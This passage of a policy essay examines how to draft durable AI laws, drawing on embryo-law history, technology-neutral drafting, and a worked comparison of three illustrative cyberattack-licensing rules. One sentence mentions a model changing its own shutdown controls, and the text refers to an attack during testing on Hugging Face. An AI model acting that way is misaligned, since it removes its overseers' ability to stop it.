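The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno noted in The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?* that a scientist who put human nerve cells into a monkey embryo faced heavy regulation, in case the animal became "smart", while an engineer trying to build a humanlike mind faced none. Governments have since passed some AI laws, but AI regulators have had to start with far fewer institutions than biology had. Cloning bans could rely on existing ethics committees, licensed clinics and registered doctors, many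 of them there to protect patients and research subjects.

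## How would a rule drafted with these lessons read?

When nuclear transfer arrived, the wording of Britain's embryo law no longer fitted the science. Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Regulatory connection II*, call this disconnection. Ideally, they write, regulation would bind to a technology and evolve with it. They list three ways to help a statute do so: neutral wording, powers for ministers to fill in details, and judges who interpret the statute by its purpose. None is certain to work, and all make it harder for people to know what the law requires.

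In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword (2019) contrasts two ways of thinking about a new technology. A "coherentist" asks how existing doctrine applies to it, as the judges did when they decided whether a cloned embryo counted as an embryo in law. A "regulatory-instrumentalist" asks whether the rules still do their job, as Parliament did when it rewrote the definition in 2008. A drafter can help judges by stating the law's purpose, and help later reformers by making the law easy to amend.

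Rules that name a technology often work poorly. The Australian legal scholar Bennett Moses points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003) that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Her *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) gives an American example of a rule tied to a device. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then meant digital tapes. People later copied music over the internet instead, and the Act did not compensate the owners for most of this copying.

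She also separates vagueness that a careful drafter could remove from uncertainty that nobody could foresee. Before IVF, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother, so no lawmaker in 1800 would have thought to define "mother". The 1990 Act's use of "fertilisation" is less excusable, because Steen Willadsen had cloned sheep without fertilisation in 1986.

### How general should the wording be?

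Bennett Moses uses car brakes to illustrate the difficulty. A law could require a specific braking technology, such as ABS. It could instead require every car to stop within a set distance on a wet road, which would treat all brakes equally but exclude a car that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A more general law could forbid designs that allow harmful collisions. The most general version, "All must act so as to preserve human life", would never become outdated, but no manufacturer could design a car from it. She advises drafting at the most general level that still works in practice.

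AI laws could similarly range from a ban on reinforcement learning, to a limit on a named ability, to a ban on dangerous AI. The last would need no updating, but developers could not tell what it prohibited.

*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) treats this as a trade-off between durability and legal certainty. The right balance depends on the law's goal, how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need to know the rules. Koops recommends mixing abstract and concrete rules at different levels of legislation and evaluating them periodically. Schuett and colleagues likewise note that the right level of detail can differ between requirements.

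The main objection to neutral wording is that it leaves the hard decisions to someone else. If a statute forbids "unsafe" models, a regulator or judge, rather than Parliament, has to decide what counts as unsafe. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) observes that a company can easily understand a rule to install a certain component, but may have to guess which technology will meet a performance standard, and that this is hardest for small companies. Some regulations therefore give examples of technologies that comply. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, questions whether neutrality achieves what legislators want.

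*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law "must not chase" technology, because forecasts are unreliable and early statutes are prone to biased enforcement and capture by the industries they regulate. The cloning clause of 1990 supports the point about forecasts. But the 14-day limit also came early, and it worked for IVF embryos because it did not depend on predicting a technique. Waiting is also a poor policy where the first serious harm may be irreversible.

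### Drafting devices and their costs

A rule can have two triggers and take effect at whichever comes first, as the 14-day rule does. The second trigger helps only if it fails in different circumstances from the first. An embryo model that skips stages can make both the day count and the primitive streak unreliable. For AI, training compute and the number of parameters would be a poor pair, because one better training method could reduce both. Compute and a capability test would be a better pair. The drawback is over-inclusion, since the rule applies to anything that meets either trigger.

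A catch-all such as "any other process" covers methods nobody has thought of, but it needs a clear noun. The American funding rider covers every means of making an embryo, but lawyers still argued about the word "organism". A catch-all also gives people less warning. Schuett cites a 1926 US Supreme Court decision against laws so vague that people "must necessarily guess" at their meaning, so a broad catch-all might not survive in an American court if violations are punishable by prison. Bennett Moses suggests defining a general term and adding examples that do not limit it, which then settle ordinary cases.

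Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Regulatory connection I*, note that where the law is unclear, the default may be that people can go ahead or that they need clear authorisation first. A list of what is permitted, like Britain's list of embryos that doctors may implant, makes authorisation the default. Barnett found 36 innovations in just two models, which suggests that a list of permitted AI training methods would need constant revision. A permitted list better suits rare and serious acts, such as letting a model change its own shutdown controls.

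A regulator can also license projects one at a time under a ceiling that it cannot raise. Progress Educational Trust's *Regulating IVF and embryo research*, a 2007 opinion piece, describes the 1990 Act as a reasonably solid combination of a broad, simplistic definition of "embryo" with permission and supervision. The definition can be crude because someone reviews each project. Licensing takes staff and time; the Monash team, for example, waited 27 months. AI also lacks a good ceiling, because a fixed amount of compute yields more ability every year.

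A power to amend by regulation lets officials update details without a new statute. Devaney (2026) notes in *Regulate to Innovate* that Britain has responded to past advances by amending the 1990 Act through both new Acts and regulations. Devaney, who chairs the Nuffield Council's working group on the 14-day rule, wants "certainty combined with flexibility".

The EU's AI Act contains a power of this kind. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the compute thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Changing a threshold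 this way is far quicker than passing a new Act, but the Commission still has to use the power.

Finally, a law can set a date for its own review. Brownsword and Goodwin quote a House of Lords committee that wanted the Food Standards Agency to review the law on novel food technologies every three years, and they ask whether there is a better way. At the pace METR reported in 2026, AI time horizons would double ten times between such reviews. A legislature can also ignore a review. An expiry date forces it to decide whether to keep the law, but then opponents can end the law by blocking its renewal.

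### Three versions of one rule

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses proposes that law reformers list what a new technology makes possible, then ask whether each existing rule applies to it and whether the rule's purpose suggests that it should. The same exercise can test a draft before it becomes law. The three rules below, invented for illustration, each aim to control the release of AI that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human direction.

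- **Training method:** Nobody may release a general-purpose AI model trained by reinforcement learning without a licence.
- **Capability:** Nobody may release an AI model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human direction, unless they have a licence.
- **Combined:** Before release, a developer must submit an AI system for testing if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or if there are reasonable grounds to believe it can carry out such an attack. If it can, the developer needs a licence. "AI system" includes any model, or group of models working together, made by any process.

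The table shows whether each rule would cover a dangerous system after five developments.

| Development | Training method | Capability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training | Yes | Yes, if someone discovers the ability | Yes, if someone has grounds for suspicion |
| Distillation | No | Yes, if someone discovers the ability | Yes |
| Heavy computation at the time of use | Usually | Unclear | Unclear |
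| Many small models acting together | Only one by one | No | Yes, but it is unclear who needs the licence |
| New architecture | No, if it learns without rewards | Yes, if a test works on it | Yes, if a test works on it |

Suppose *more efficient training* lets a developer produce the dangerous ability with 10^24 operations, still using reinforcement learning. The training-method rule applies because it does not depend on the amount of compute. The capability rule applies too, but a small developer may never test for the ability, and the regulator has little reason to look. The model falls below the combined rule's compute trigger, so that rule takes effect only if someone has reasonable grounds for suspicion.

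In *distillation*, a second company trains a small model to imitate the answers of a dangerous one. The training-method rule does not cover the small model, because it learns by imitation. The capability rule covers it but has the same problem of discovery. The combined rule does better, because copying a model known to be dangerous is a reasonable ground for testing the copy.

*Heavy computation at the time of use* makes the word "can" unclear. An attacker who makes enough attempts may succeed with a model that never succeeded for its testers, and neither the capability rule nor the combined rule specifies how many attempts count. The training-method rule doesn't depend on the number of attempts. It would usually apply, since most leading models have had some reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't cover a model trained without any.

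In the *many small models* case, no model can carry out the attack alone, but a hundred can together. The capability rule refers to "an AI model", so it does not cover the group. The training-method rule requires a licence for each model that learned from rewards, but nobody examines the models together. The combined rule expressly covers the group. However, if a customer assembled the group from models made by five companies, the rule does not settle who the developer is.

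The training-method rule would cover a *new architecture* that used reinforcement learning, but not one that learned without rewards. The other two rules apply to any design, but a test written for chatbots may not work on a very different machine. The compute trigger could also fail if the new system ran on analogue chips, which do not perform countable arithmetic operations. The combined rule would then depend on its second trigger.

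The table records only the dangerous systems that each rule misses. The training-method rule would be the easiest for developers to apply, but it would require a licence for most commercial chatbots. The combined rule misses the fewest dangerous systems, but largely because of the words "reasonable grounds", the vaguest in the three drafts.

### Who decides doubtful cases?

The developer decides first whether there are reasonable grounds to test its own model, and it has a financial interest in finding none. If the regulator disagrees, the dispute may go to court.

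Courts must decide the cases brought to them, even when it is unclear which rule applies. Bennett Moses describes a 1955 English case about a contract accepted by telex, a machine that sent typed messages instantly. The law had one rule for acceptance by telephone and another for acceptance by post, and telex resembled both. The court chose the telephone rule, though she thinks there was a good argument for the postal rule. A judge asked whether a hundred cooperating models are one "system" would face a similar choice. But courts can't rule until someone brings a case, which may happen only after the harm.

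A specialist regulator can act sooner. In 2007 Bennett Moses relied heavily on the American *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so American judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means. If Congress wants a new AI regulator to define terms such as "system", it should expressly give it that power.

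Written notice would make a catch-all rule less unfair. The regulator would tell a developer that a system was covered, and criminal penalties would apply only to what the developer did afterwards.

### Loosening by amendment

Officials can use an amending power to weaken a rule as well as to strengthen it. The Commission, for example, could raise the compute threshold to the level France and Germany wanted. The change would take effect unless the European Parliament blocked it by a majority of all its members, not just of those voting, or the Council blocked it by a qualified majority. In Britain, the regulations on mitochondrial donation could not take effect until both Houses approved them.

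A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise as those models improve, so officials could present a concession to industry as a technical update. A statement of purpose in the statute would make that harder.

In the 2008 law, Parliament also let ministers extend the meaning of "embryo" but not narrow it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does the opposite for AI, since officials could raise its compute threshold but not lower it, and a higher threshold narrows the law's reach. *Law Proofing the Future* raises the danger of regulatory capture, and a power only to tighten carries that risk too. A large AI company might welcome a lower threshold if the extra duties fell mainly on smaller rivals. Officials should therefore have to publish their reasons for a change in either direction.

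### A revised draft

With these repairs, the combined rule might read as follows. It is again only an illustration, and its numbers are placeholders.

1. The purpose of this law is to prevent the release of AI systems that can carry out serious cyberattacks without human direction, except under licence.
2. Before release, a developer must submit a system for testing if its training took more than 10^25 operations, if it learned from the outputs of a licensed system, or if the regulator has given written notice, whichever comes first.
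3. Nobody may release a system without a licence if it completes the regulator's test attack within a computing budget set by regulation.
4. "System" includes any model, or group of models working together, made by any process. Anyone who combines models into a system is its developer.
5. The regulator may lower the threshold in clause 2 or raise the budget in clause 3, with published reasons. The legislature must approve any change in the other direction.
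6. The regulator must review both numbers every six months, and the legislature must review the whole law after three years.

Clause 2 replaces "reasonable grounds" with events that a developer can recognise, but a cheaply trained dangerous model stays outside the rule until the regulator hears of it, unless the model learned from a licensed system. Clause 3 sets how much computation a tester should use, but this budget is a proxy, and it will become too small as computation gets cheaper unless the regulator raises it. The draft also applies only at release, so it would not prevent an attack during testing, like the one on Hugging Face. Covering internal use would help, but the regulator would need access to systems that a company had not announced and might still be training.
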